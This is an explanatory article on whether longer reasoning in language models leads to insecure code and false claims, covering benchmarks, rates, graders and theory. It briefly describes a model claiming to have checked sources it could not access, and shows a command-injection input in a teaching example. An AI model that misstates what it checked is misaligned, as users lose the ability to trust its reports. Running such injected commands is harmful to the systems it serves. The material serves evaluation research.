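# Insecure Code and False Claims in the Output of Reasoning Models

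## What long reasoning is and what harms are attributed to it

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. The first prominent example was o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. These models do very well on mathematics and programming problems, and people now use them to write software and look up facts. Some safety researchers worry that long reasoning may also introduce security vulnerabilities into code and false claims into answers. The evidence is mixed, and it differs between code and facts.

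### How a reasoning model reaches an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, the text of its intermediate steps, and then the final answer. The trace often reads like scratch work. In one trace published by DeepSeek's researchers, a model squared both sides of an equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and went back to the start of the derivation. Because the answer depends on the trace, a mistake in the trace can carry over into the answer, and correcting it in the trace can prevent that.

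Users do not always see the reasoning trace. DeepSeek-R1 displays its trace in full. OpenAI bills developers for the tokens in the trace but does not show them the text. Users of Anthropic's chat app for its Claude models can open a summary of the trace, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained such a model. The researchers started from a model that had only learned to predict text and applied reinforcement learning, a procedure that scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They sampled 16 outputs for each question. Each output earned one reward for a correct final answer and an equal reward for keeping the reasoning in its designated place. To judge correctness, a program compared mathematical answers with the known results and ran submitted code against test cases, without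 grading the steps that led to them.

The training algorithm then compares each output with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of output i, and A_i sets how strongly the update pushes the model toward or away from that output. If all 16 outputs follow the format and 4 are correct, each correct output gets an A_i of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update applies to the whole output, so a trace that ended in a correct answer becomes more likely along with the answer.

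This reward gives no credit for length, yet responses grew steadily longer during training, while the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The likely reason is that attempts in which the model checked its work or tried a second approach reached the right answer more often, so the updates reinforced them. When the researchers raised the limit on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, both length and performance jumped. Other groups that tried to reproduce the method ended up with responses of different lengths. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of those attempts, reports about 9,000 tokens for a project with a limit of 24,000 and about 5,000 for one with a limit of 16,000.

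Rewarding length directly does not seem to have the same effect. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding a small image-and-text model for longer responses made them much longer but left accuracy roughly flat. This was one small model, but the result is a reason not to equate a trace's length with its usefulness.

Users can adjust how long a trained model reasons, usually through a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's levels run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", although not every model supports every level. A response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI suggests its second-highest level for security and code review, among other tasks, which implies that it doesn't expect longer reasoning to make code less secure.

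Anthropic's developer page *Effort* describes the effort setting as a signal to the model, not a strict token budget. At the lowest level, Claude may skip the trace on simple tasks, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) used effort levels for some models and token budgets for others. For models with neither setting, they added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to end its trace, which made it continue.

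### Insecure code and false claims

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can use. Suppose that a programmer asks for a Python function that reports whether a server is online, and a model returns this:

```python
import os

def is_online(host):
    return os.system("ping -c 1 " + host) == 0
```

The function correctly returns True when given the address of a running server that answers pings. But it pastes the address into a command line and passes the whole line to the operating system's shell, which treats a semicolon as a separator between commands. If a website passes visitors' input to this function, a visitor can enter `example.com; cat /etc/passwd`, and the server will run the ping and then print its list of user accounts. Another command in the same place could delete files. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws, lists this one as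 CWE-78, command injection. A safer version passes the address to the ping program as a separate argument, so no shell interprets it.

This function would earn full reward under a scheme like the one DeepSeek's researchers used for code, provided that the test cases contained only ordinary addresses. A model can therefore earn full reward without learning to avoid the flaw, though this does not show that such training makes code less secure.

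In the field, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, with no intention to deceive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which distinguishes them from errors that nobody would believe, such as garbled spelling.

Zhao and colleagues give an example from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which was asked about a researcher's recognition by the AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. At low effort, the model considered a few possibilities and then declined to answer. At high effort, it wrote that the recognition came "maybe in 2005", and later that it was "fairly sure it's 2005". It mentioned checking the man's CV and the list of fellows on the society's website, but it had no access to outside sources and could have checked neither. Its final answer was wrong.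 Zhao and colleagues chose this trace to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

A hallucination becomes misinformation when it reaches people who may believe it or pass it on. The wrong year in this example went to an automated grader and misled nobody. If a student had copied it into an essay, or an editor into a biography, it would have become misinformation. A false statement in a reasoning trace reaches the user only if the trace is displayed or the final answer repeats the statement. Invented support may make the harm worse, because a reader who sees a reference to an official list has less reason to check the year. A test that counts hallucinations therefore measures how many false statements a model produces, not how many people come to believe them.

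Similarly, vulnerable code does damage only if someone deploys it and an attacker finds the flaw.

### Where the claim comes from

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote in the abstract of *SafeChain* that a long chain of thought does not in itself guarantee safe output, and gave "the introduction of security vulnerabilities in code or the spread of misinformation" as possible consequences. They repeated the point in the introduction and added that misinformation could distort what students learn. They cited no evidence for either harm in either place.

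Jiang and colleagues asserted the two harms but did not test for either. Their safety experiments measured how reasoning models respond to prompts that ask for something a developer's policies forbid. They also ran coding benchmarks, but these scored only whether the programs worked, so a function like the one above would have passed. Their wording is also cautious. The lack of a guarantee does not show whether long reasoning makes things worse, because even a training method that halved the number of vulnerabilities in a model's code would not guarantee safe code.

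The gap between the sentence and the experiments comes from the difference between unintended and requested harm. Unintended harm occurs in ordinary use, such as when the programmer who wanted to know whether a server was online gets code with a security hole, or when a person who asks for a year gets the wrong one. Someone who asks for malware or a fabricated news story about a vaccine requests the harm. An intermediate case is when a third party hides instructions in a document that the model reads, because the third party intends the harm but the user does not.

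A model needs different abilities for harmful requests and ordinary ones. It should refuse a request for malware, but refusing would not help the programmer, who has a legitimate task and needs secure code. The person who asks for a year needs either the right year or an admission that the model does not know. A model could refuse every harmful request and still write the injectable function, so its score on harmful requests, good or bad, is weak evidence about ordinary use.

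Some of the literature draws the line elsewhere. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), separates risks in standard use from deliberate attacks. It counts compliance with plainly worded harmful requests as a risk of standard use, because the user uses no trick. Its other headings for standard use are misbehaviour by autonomous models, differences between languages, and models that handle images. None of these headings is for insecure code or false answers given in reply to an innocent question.

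### Three claims that need different evidence

People discussing these harms often conflate three claims: that reasoning models produce them, that reasoning models produce more of them than comparable models without reasoning, and that longer reasoning in the same model causes more of them.

Even without a comparison, one confirmed case is enough to show that reasoning models produce these harms. The rate over many tasks shows how often they occur. In one confirmed case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and it invented a title and gave the wrong year.

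GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, neither of which is a reasoning model, also got the title and the year wrong when asked the same question. DeepSeek-V3, which also lacks long reasoning, gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, despite an instruction to answer only if it knew. A reasoning model's mistakes therefore aren't evidence that its reasoning caused them. To show that reasoning models do worse, a researcher has to give the same tasks to two models that are similar in size, training data and age but differ in their training to reason.

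It is hard to find two models that differ only in their use of long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same base model, so they are a better match than two models from different companies. But R1's training also included worked examples and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and any of these could cause a difference between the two.

To test whether longer reasoning causes more harm, a researcher needs to vary how much the same model reasons on the same tasks. Checking whether a model's longer answers contain more errors is not enough. OpenAI notes that its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, so long traces are more common on hard problems, where errors would be common anyway.

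Even when researchers compare a model with itself at different effort settings, more than the reasoning trace may change. Anthropic says that effort affects all the tokens in a response, including the visible text and calls to outside tools, although for some of its models it says effort barely changes the length of the reply. If a model also runs more searches or tests at high effort, those may be why its error rate changes. On several of the newest models, the trace cannot be switched off. GPT-6 Astra does not accept the setting "none", and Claude Opus 5.5 reasons at every effort level. Outside researchers can therefore compare different amounts of reasoning on these models, but have no results without reasoning to use as a baseline.

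The answers to the three questions can also conflict. Imagine a model without reasoning that gets 40 of 100 factual questions wrong, and a comparable reasoning model that gets 20 wrong at low effort and 25 at high effort. Longer reasoning does harm in this example because it adds five wrong answers, but the reasoning model is more accurate than the other model at either setting. The better choice is therefore the reasoning model, set to low effort for questions of this kind.

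## How insecure code and false claims are measured

Comparing low and high reasoning effort requires counting failures at each setting. Researchers count flaws in code by scanning the program's text, running the program on prepared attack inputs, or setting it up as a live application and trying to break in. They usually count false claims by comparing a model's answers with reference answers. The methods for code disagree often enough that the choice of method can change a conclusion, as can the choice of which rate to compute from the same counts.

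### Static analysis

A static analyser, such as CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit, searches source code for flaws without running it. It applies a set of rules, many of them tied to a CWE number. A rule for command injection might look for outside input that reaches a call to `os.system`, as it does in the ping function above. Static analysers are fast and give the same result every time, and the early security benchmarks for model-written code relied on them.

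A rule matches particular ways of writing a program, but the same mistake can usually be written in many ways. For example, a website that should redirect visitors only to a trusted domain might check only that the domain's name appears somewhere in the address. An attacker could then put that name into an address of their own. One CodeQL rule looks for careless checks that use Python's `in`, `startswith` or `endswith`. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

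Missing checks are especially hard for analysers to find. According to *SPLASH* (2026), analysers are very good at spotting dangerous code, such as a database query built by joining strings. But if a programmer forgets to add a check that a user has permission to see a page, there is often no pattern for a rule to match.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compares two analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, with human labels on model-written code. The human labels marked 39% of the samples as vulnerable. CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable samples (its recall), and 67% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable (its precision). In 100 samples, it would catch about 13 of the 39 vulnerable ones, miss 26 and raise six or seven false alarms. Semgrep rated 60% of the samples secure, close to the human figure of 61%, but it agreed with the human label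 on only 65% of individual samples. Chance alone would produce about 52% agreement at those overall rates. The human labels covered only the CWE that each task targeted, so some samples labelled secure may have had other flaws.

An earlier check found a wider gap. On code from GitHub Copilot, CodeQL found the targeted flaw in 18.46% of samples and human reviewers found it in 73.84%, as de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) recount in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*

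The analysers' errors also depend heavily on the tasks. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares analysers with security tests on two benchmarks. On SecEvalPlus, between 62.0% and 87.3% of working programs failed a security test, yet the analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of them. RiskyPy consists of tasks whose solutions analysers tend to flag. On this benchmark, the analysers caught at least 80% of the insecure programs, but they also flagged 75.5% to 89.6% of all working programs, so a flagged program was barely more likely to be insecure than any other.

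This matters when testing reasoning effort because longer reasoning may change the style of the code. If a model at high effort writes its own helper function instead of calling a well-known risky one, the number of flags could fall even though the flaw remains.

### Security tests

A security test runs the program on an input an attacker might use and checks what happens. For the ping function, a test could pass in `example.com; touch /tmp/hacked` and then look for a new file at `/tmp/hacked`. If the file exists, the injected command ran.

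CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 CWEs. For each task, the model receives a description of a function, its inputs and outputs, and sometimes a few examples. The prompt doesn't mention security, because a typical user may not think of it. One set of tests checks that the function works, and another checks for the security flaw. The security tests can check more than the function's output. They use a time limit to detect functions that an attacker could use to stall a server. They detect memory errors in C with a tool that reports any access outside the permitted range.

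Peng and colleagues also wrote at least two working solutions for each task, one secure and one insecure, and checked that the secure one passed the security tests and the insecure one failed them. This shows that each task has at least one secure solution that passes the tests.

*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 98 cases drawn from real vulnerabilities in Alibaba's internal code. In each case, the model must write or repair one function inside a complete project. A program runs the functional tests first. If the code fails, the model gets the error messages and can try again, up to three times by default. Only code that passes these tests is then tested for security.

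Some flaws in SecCodeBench-V2 have no clear attack input. For example, a password written into the source code is a vulnerability, but the program behaves normally whatever the input. For these cases, several language models review the code and vote on whether it is secure. Voting reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but it doesn't help if most of the models miss the same flaw.

The SecCodePLT benchmark classifies programs as failing, working but insecure, or working and secure. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that only about 60% of SecCodePLT's secure-coding tasks have tests that run the code. The rest use rule-based checks, so a score over the whole benchmark combines results from two methods with different kinds of error.

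Code can pass these tests and still be insecure. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker may succeed with an input the tests did not try. Each CWEval task is also a single function built around one type of weakness, so the tasks cannot reveal flaws that arise from how parts of an application interact.

False alarms should be rarer than with static analysis, because a program must misbehave to fail a test. Peng and colleagues don't report a measured false-alarm rate. De Moura and colleagues later reused the benchmark on 32 models and reported making only three minor fixes to its tests, which is weak evidence that false alarms are rare.

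### Working exploits

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing complete backends, the parts of web applications that run on the server and handle requests from users. It has 28 scenarios, including a calculator, a forum and a service that stores credit card numbers. A model has to build each scenario in 14 frameworks (collections of ready-made code for building web applications) across six programming languages, which gives 392 tasks.

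For each task, the researchers run the finished application in an isolated environment, send it ordinary requests to see whether it works, and then attack it. In the calculator task, for example, the application receives an arithmetic expression as text and returns the result. The easiest solution in most languages is to execute the text as code, which gives the right answer to `2+2` but also lets an attacker run any program on the server. To test for this flaw, the researchers send such a program and check whether it ran.

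Security experts listed likely attacks for each scenario and extended the list after studying solutions by GPT-4o and by human programmers. Some exploits only send requests, as an outside attacker would, while others also check the application's database afterwards for passwords stored without protection. Each scenario tests for 3.3 CWEs on average.

A successful exploit is strong evidence of a vulnerability, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of security, so Vero and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how secure the code is. They acknowledge that a static analyser can, in principle, consider every path through a program, while an exploit covers only the paths it takes. The experts refined their attacks using existing solutions, so the attacks may have missed flaws in programs with an unusual design. If longer reasoning produces unusual designs more often, BaxBench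 could undercount their flaws.

The measured rate of insecure code depends heavily on the benchmark. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave six open reasoning models tasks from two benchmarks. On CWEval, 13% to 36% of the working programs were insecure, compared with 43% to 61% on SecCodeBench. A low-effort result from one benchmark therefore cannot serve as the baseline for a high-effort result from the other.

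### Rates for insecure code

Once the tests have run, each program falls into one of three groups: it does not work, it works but is insecure, or it works and is secure. Suppose that there are *n* programs, of which *w* work and *s* both work and are secure. Two rates follow:

correct-and-secure rate = s / n

insecure share of working code = (w − s) / w

The correct-and-secure rate is the share of all tasks on which the code passes both the functional and the security tests. Peng and colleagues call it func-sec@1, and Vero and colleagues call it sec_pass@1. De Moura and colleagues measure the share of working code that is insecure, which they call the Conditional Vulnerability Rate.

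The two rates answer different questions, and neither gives the number of vulnerable programs that a developer might end up using. Suppose that a model attempts 100 tasks at low effort and the same 100 at high effort:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 60 | 80 |
| Working but insecure | 24 | 28 |
| Working and secure | 36 | 52 |
| Correct-and-secure rate | 36% | 52% |
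| Insecure share of working code | 40% | 35% |

Both rates improve at high effort, but the number of working programs with a vulnerability rises from 24 to 28. A developer who used every working program would deploy four more vulnerable programs and 16 more secure ones, and any single working program would be less likely to have a flaw. Reporting only the higher count or only the lower rate of vulnerabilities would be misleading.

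The lower insecure share doesn't show that high effort fixed any flaws, either. The 60 programs that worked at low effort might have come out the same at high effort, with 24 still insecure, while only 4 of the 20 newly working programs were insecure. The insecure share would fall to 35% even though no flawed program became secure. Researchers can check for this by comparing the insecure share on only those tasks that the model solved at both settings.

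The insecure share of working code can also fall while a model gets worse overall. Peng and colleagues tested a small model, CodeLlama-7B, before and after training with SafeCoder, a method meant to make generated code more secure. The share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both correct and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. The insecure share of working code dropped slightly, from about 55% to 52%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether.

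Some older studies measured security without checking whether the code worked. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) describes a program that did nothing useful and would still pass every security test. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), CodeQL rated 54.6% of a SafeCoder model's programs secure, but only 10.2% of all its programs also worked and satisfied the other analysers. The drop combines broken programs with flaws that CodeQL missed, so it does not measure either problem alone.

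#### Several attempts per task

The "1" in func-sec@1 means that the model gets one attempt. Researchers also report the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works and is secure. If a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them work and are secure, the estimate for that task is

func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. The fraction is the probability that all *k* chosen programs are bad. If 10 of 100 programs are good, func-sec@1 is 10% and func-sec@10 is about 67%.

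A high value at *k* = 10 shows that the model can write a secure program, but that is of little use to a developer who can't tell which of the ten programs is secure. For ordinary use, *k* = 1 is more relevant. The choice of *k* can also affect a study's conclusions. De Moura and colleagues found that some model families improved significantly from one version to another at *k* = 50 but not at *k* = 1.

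#### Flaws per thousand lines

A third measure divides the number of flaws by the amount of code:

flaws per thousand lines = 1,000 × flaws / lines of code

*Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) reports the total number of weaknesses, the average per program and the average per line. In one result, 19 weaknesses come to 0.153 per program and 0.013 per line, or 13 per thousand lines.

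Longer code lowers the density of flaws even if no flaw is removed. Suppose a model writes 60 programs of 50 lines each, and these 3,000 lines contain 24 flaws, or 8 per thousand lines. If the model at high effort writes the same programs but adds comments and error messages until each has 80 lines, there are 24 flaws in 4,800 lines, or 5 per thousand. The density has fallen by more than a third, although an attacker can still exploit the same 24 flaws.

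Something similar happens with real files. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) studied infrastructure-as-code files, which describe the servers, storage and access rules for a cloud system. Static analysers reported 4.51 problems per declared resource (such as a server or a storage area) in human-written files with only one resource, and 1.10 in those with twenty or more. Shaw therefore compared only files of similar size.

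Raw totals have the opposite problem, because they can favor a model that produces little usable code. The model with the fewest reported problems in Shaw's study, phi3, produced almost no usable infrastructure and had the worst rate per resource. Secure code may also need to be longer. In BaxBench, programs that withstood the exploits averaged 5.9% more tokens than working programs that did not, and for the calculator the difference was 15.1%. An increase in length at high effort could therefore be padding, useful protection or both, and the density does not show which.

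### Rates for false claims

The simplest factual tests use closed-book questions, which a model must answer from what it learned in training, without search or documents. SimpleQA asks short questions on topics from science to the arts. FACTS Parametric does the same with questions that reflect what people want to know in real life. An answer is correct if it matches the reference answer, wrong if it does not, and an abstention if the model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Each outcome gives a rate:

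accuracy = correct answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions

abstention rate = abstentions / all questions

The three rates add up to 100%. Some researchers divide wrong answers by attempted questions instead, which gives a different number and needs a different name, such as the error rate among attempts.

Accuracy alone does not show how much a model guesses. Suppose that a model at low effort answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 45. At high effort it answers all 100, with 42 correct and 58 wrong. Accuracy improves by two points, but the hallucination rate almost quadruples, from 15% to 58%, and the error rate among attempted questions rises from 27% to 58%.

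The hallucination rate is just as misleading on its own, since a model that declines every question scores a perfect 0%. Abstention also depends strongly on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers removed the instruction for those two. Each model can still be compared fairly with itself at different effort levels, but the hallucination rates of those two cannot be compared fairly with the rest.

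#### Long answers

Many real answers contain several facts, and some may be true while others are false. Researchers can split such an answer into separate claims and check each one. For example, consider the sentence "Ada Lovelace, who was born in London in 1815, published notes on the Analytical Engine in 1843 and won a medal from the Royal Society." It contains four claims: her place of birth, her year of birth, the notes and the medal. The first three are true and the medal is invented. The answer's factual precision is

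factual precision = supported claims / all checkable claims = 3 / 4 = 75%

A very short answer can reach 100% precision with a single safe claim. Precision should therefore be reported with the number of claims or a measure of how much of the question the answer covered. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies that found lower factual precision in longer responses. If a model's visible answers get longer at high effort, a fall in precision may come from the length of the answer rather than the reasoning before it.

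The checking can also go wrong. A claim such as "he won it in 1990" is hard to check without the sentence before it. If the checker cannot find a source for a true but obscure claim, it may count the claim as false.

#### Answers about a document

In another type of test, the model summarizes a document or answers a question based on it. The grader checks whether each statement follows from the document, which researchers call faithfulness. A faithful statement can still be false, so if a leaflet gives the wrong dose for a medicine, a model that repeats the dose is graded as faithful and one that corrects it from memory is graded as unfaithful.

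Document tests and closed-book tests measure different abilities. In a document test, the model has all the information it needs and must read it carefully and add nothing. A closed-book question requires it to recall a fact that it may never have learned. More reasoning could plausibly help with one and not the other, so a model's result on one test is weak evidence of how it will do on the other.

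### Automated graders

People cannot read every answer in a large experiment, so researchers often use a language model to grade them. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the reference answer and each model's answer, and had it label the latter "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". They compared 300 randomly chosen grades with human judgments and found two disagreements. This error rate, below 1%, is small compared with changes of several percentage points. The grading task is also easy, because the answers are short and the grader is given the correct one.

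Graders do worse on questions of judgment. Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners and a language model to rate the scenarios in his benchmark. The model agreed with the human consensus 94.4% of the time on whether a scenario contained made-up details, but only 27.8% of the time on whether its architecture made sense. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 for the first question and 0.18 for the second. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement when one answer is very common, because a grader that always gives that answer is usually right.

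The three practitioners agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on whether a scenario posed a meaningful security decision, so their labels are not a reliable standard for checking the grader.

Grader errors distort a comparison between effort levels most when they affect one level more than the other. For example, a grader might be more lenient toward long, confident answers, and a model may give more of them at high effort. A single accuracy figure for the grader would not reveal this, so it is better to have people label a sample from each effort level and compare the grader's errors on the two samples.

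### Scoring the trace, the answer or both

Unlike older models, reasoning models produce a reasoning trace, so researchers can look for flaws and false claims in the trace, the final answer or both.

Models often draft a program in the trace before delivering it. In the study by Han and colleagues, between 52.4% and 99.8% of the delivered lines appeared word for word in a draft in the trace. If researchers counted every flaw in both the trace and the delivered code, they would count many twice and include flaws that the model noticed and fixed before it answered. Han and colleagues ran the security tests on the delivered code only, and called a program insecure if it worked but failed at least one of them.

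False claims are harder to count in a trace because many of its statements are only guesses. When gpt-oss-20b wrote "maybe in 2005" in the trace described earlier, it had not yet committed to the year. A grader that treats every guess as a claim would probably find more false claims at high effort because the trace is longer. If the grader ignored guesses instead, it would need a rule for when a guess becomes a claim.

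The final answer is the better place to measure harm to users who see only the answer. If an application displays the trace, researchers should also score the trace and report that result separately. They can do this only for models that reveal the trace. Han and colleagues left GPT and Gemini models out of their study because these return only summaries of the trace, and a summary may omit the false statement or flawed draft a researcher is looking for.

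### Controls for a fair test of reasoning length

Even with reliable tests, researchers can mistake the effect of some other difference for an effect of reasoning. The most basic control is to use the same model at every effort level. The other settings should also stay the same, but this is not always possible. Shaw compared Claude Opus 4.6 with and without extended thinking. The runs without it used a temperature of 0.2, but the developer requires a temperature of 1.0 when thinking is on. Temperature controls the randomness in the choice of each token, so it could account for part of any difference between the runs.

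The prompt should also be identical. When Peng and colleagues added an instruction to write secure code, Claude 3.5 Haiku's func-sec@10 rose from 56.5% to 66.3%, while Llama 3.1 70B's func-sec@1 fell from 39.6% to 36.9%. In BaxBench, a general reminder to follow good security practice helped the three reasoning models considerably but made no significant difference to the other models, so a study that includes such a reminder may find a larger benefit from reasoning than one that does not. Results with and without a reminder are both useful, since some developers ask for secure code and others don't.

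A model needs enough tokens to finish its response at every effort level. CWEval originally allowed 2,048 tokens per response, which a reasoning model can use up before it writes any code. De Moura and colleagues raised the limit to 65,536 for most models. Under the old limit, a model would have failed more functional tests at high effort, and its correct-and-secure rate would have dropped for a reason unrelated to security. A budget that is too small can also exaggerate the benefit of longer reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 often could not complete its reasoning at the lowest budgets, so part of its improvement with more tokens came from being able to finish.

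Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. SecCodeBench-V2 lets a model repair code that fails the functional tests. If the model fails more often at low effort, it gets more retries at that setting, and each retry gives it more tokens and new information. Researchers can avoid this by reporting first-attempt results.

Researchers also need to measure how many reasoning tokens the model used. In Shaw's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking used a median of 29 reasoning tokens on simple tasks and 151 on complex ones. Results from those runs are evidence about how the model performs with very little reasoning, even though extended thinking was on. By contrast, in tests by Zhao and colleagues, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort.

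A model can write a secure program on one attempt and an insecure one on the next, so a fair test needs repeated samples. Vero and colleagues took ten samples per task from non-reasoning models but only one from reasoning models, because of the cost. De Moura and colleagues took 100 per task from every model.

In the 100-task example, the insecure share of working programs fell by five percentage points, from 24 of 60 to 28 of 80. If the programs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about eight points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Ten samples per task would reduce the standard error to about 2.6 points if the samples were independent, but attempts at the same task tend to share the same mistake, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. De Moura and colleagues account for this by grouping samples by task in their statistical analysis. Taking more samples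 per task improves the estimate for the tasks in the benchmark, but testing whether the result holds for other kinds of code requires more tasks.

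## Theoretical arguments about what longer reasoning can and cannot fix

A fair comparison of effort levels can show whether failures rise or fall, but not why. Theory can help explain the change by distinguishing failures that occur because the model lacks information from those that occur because it does not use information it has. Longer reasoning can only help with the second kind.

### Facts the model never learned

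Suppose someone asks a model for a person's birthday, but the date isn't in its training data or hinted at in the question, and the model can't look it up. However long it reasons, it can only use the information it already has. Zhao and colleagues formalized this intuition as a theorem.

They model such a question as an arbitrary fact. It has a finite list of candidate answers, each equally likely to be correct, and the answers to other questions reveal nothing about this one. The theorem uses these symbols:

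- c is the question.
- A is the correct answer, one of m candidates.
- p̂ is the trained model, which does not change while it answers.
- T is the transcript, meaning everything the model produces on the way to its answer, including the reasoning trace.
- R is the final answer.

The theorem also uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if the two are unrelated. One bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely candidates.

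The correct answer can affect the final answer only through a chain:

A → p̂ → T → R

The fact may have shaped the model during training, the model produces the transcript, and the final answer comes from the transcript. A standard result called the data processing inequality states that no link in such a chain can add information about the start of it. Therefore

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

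where "| c" means that the question is given. The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the trained model does. This holds for a transcript of any length. It also holds if the model answers the question 100 times and takes a majority vote, because all 100 answers come from the same model.

Fano's inequality, another standard result, turns this limit on information into a limit on accuracy:

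accuracy ≤ (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m

For the unknown birthday, there are 365 candidates and the model has no information, so the bound on accuracy is log 2 / log 365, or about 12%. Random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time (1 in 365), and no method can do better without information. The bound is much higher because the proof replaces a term that depends on the error rate with its largest possible value, log 2. Keeping the exact term lowers the bound to about 0.7%. The formula is a poor estimate of how accurate a model will be, but it proves that more reasoning can't make up for missing information.

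Models often have partial information. If a model has learned only that a person was born in autumn, it has about two bits of information about their birthday, and its best guess is right about 1 time in 91. A model that answers hastily might not use the season, and its guess would then be right 1 time in 365. Longer reasoning could raise its accuracy to about 1 in 91, but no higher.

Zhao and colleagues call a question compute-limited if the model has enough information to answer it but fails to use that information, and information-limited if the model does not have enough. Counting letters is compute-limited. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1 counts the letters reliably by spelling the word out in its trace.

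Many questions require both facts and reasoning. To work out how old a scientist was when she won a prize, a model needs two dates and a subtraction. Longer reasoning can correct the subtraction, but it can't supply a missing date.

The theorem has limits. If one candidate is far more likely than the rest, a model can often be right by choosing it, even with no information about the particular case. The theorem also assumes that the model has no outside sources. A search tool adds information and raises the highest accuracy the model can reach. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, more reasoning improved a model's accuracy with search but not without it.

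The number of facts a model is missing depends on its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of facts that appear exactly once to estimate the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training on text. Country capitals appear many times, so models rarely get them wrong. The estimate does not cover later training, which can teach a model to decline to answer.

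### Answering more often without knowing more

The theorem limits accuracy, but a user is misled by wrong answers, not by abstentions. Every attempted answer is either right or wrong, so

hallucination rate = answer rate − accuracy

If longer reasoning makes a model answer more often without making it more accurate, its hallucination rate must rise. For example, a model might be asked for birthdays it has no information about. If it answers 10% of the questions and abstains on the rest, almost all of its answers are wrong and its hallucination rate is just under 10%. If it answers 90%, the rate is just under 90%, while its accuracy is still below 0.3%.

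The theorem does not predict that models will answer more often. Zhao and colleagues state that they observed changes in the answer rate but did not derive them. In their experiments, some models answered more questions at high effort and others answered fewer.

Longer reasoning could even help a model decide when to abstain, since the model only needs to recognize that it doesn't know the date, and it may be able to tell this from its own behavior. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Kalai. A model that does this could compare the dates and conclude that it doesn't know the answer.

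Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a version of this idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers agreed and abstained if they did not. This reduced wrong answers for all four models without any outside information. It also reduced correct answers, because a model sometimes gives the right answer only one of the two times.

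This result may not carry over to a single long trace. The two answers in the experiment were independent, but a second attempt within a trace comes after the first and may repeat it. Agreement between the two attempts would then be weak evidence that either is right.

### The incentive to guess

A developer might hesitate to adopt this method because it lowers accuracy, the figure that most benchmarks report. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that grading by accuracy is a major reason hallucinations persist. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

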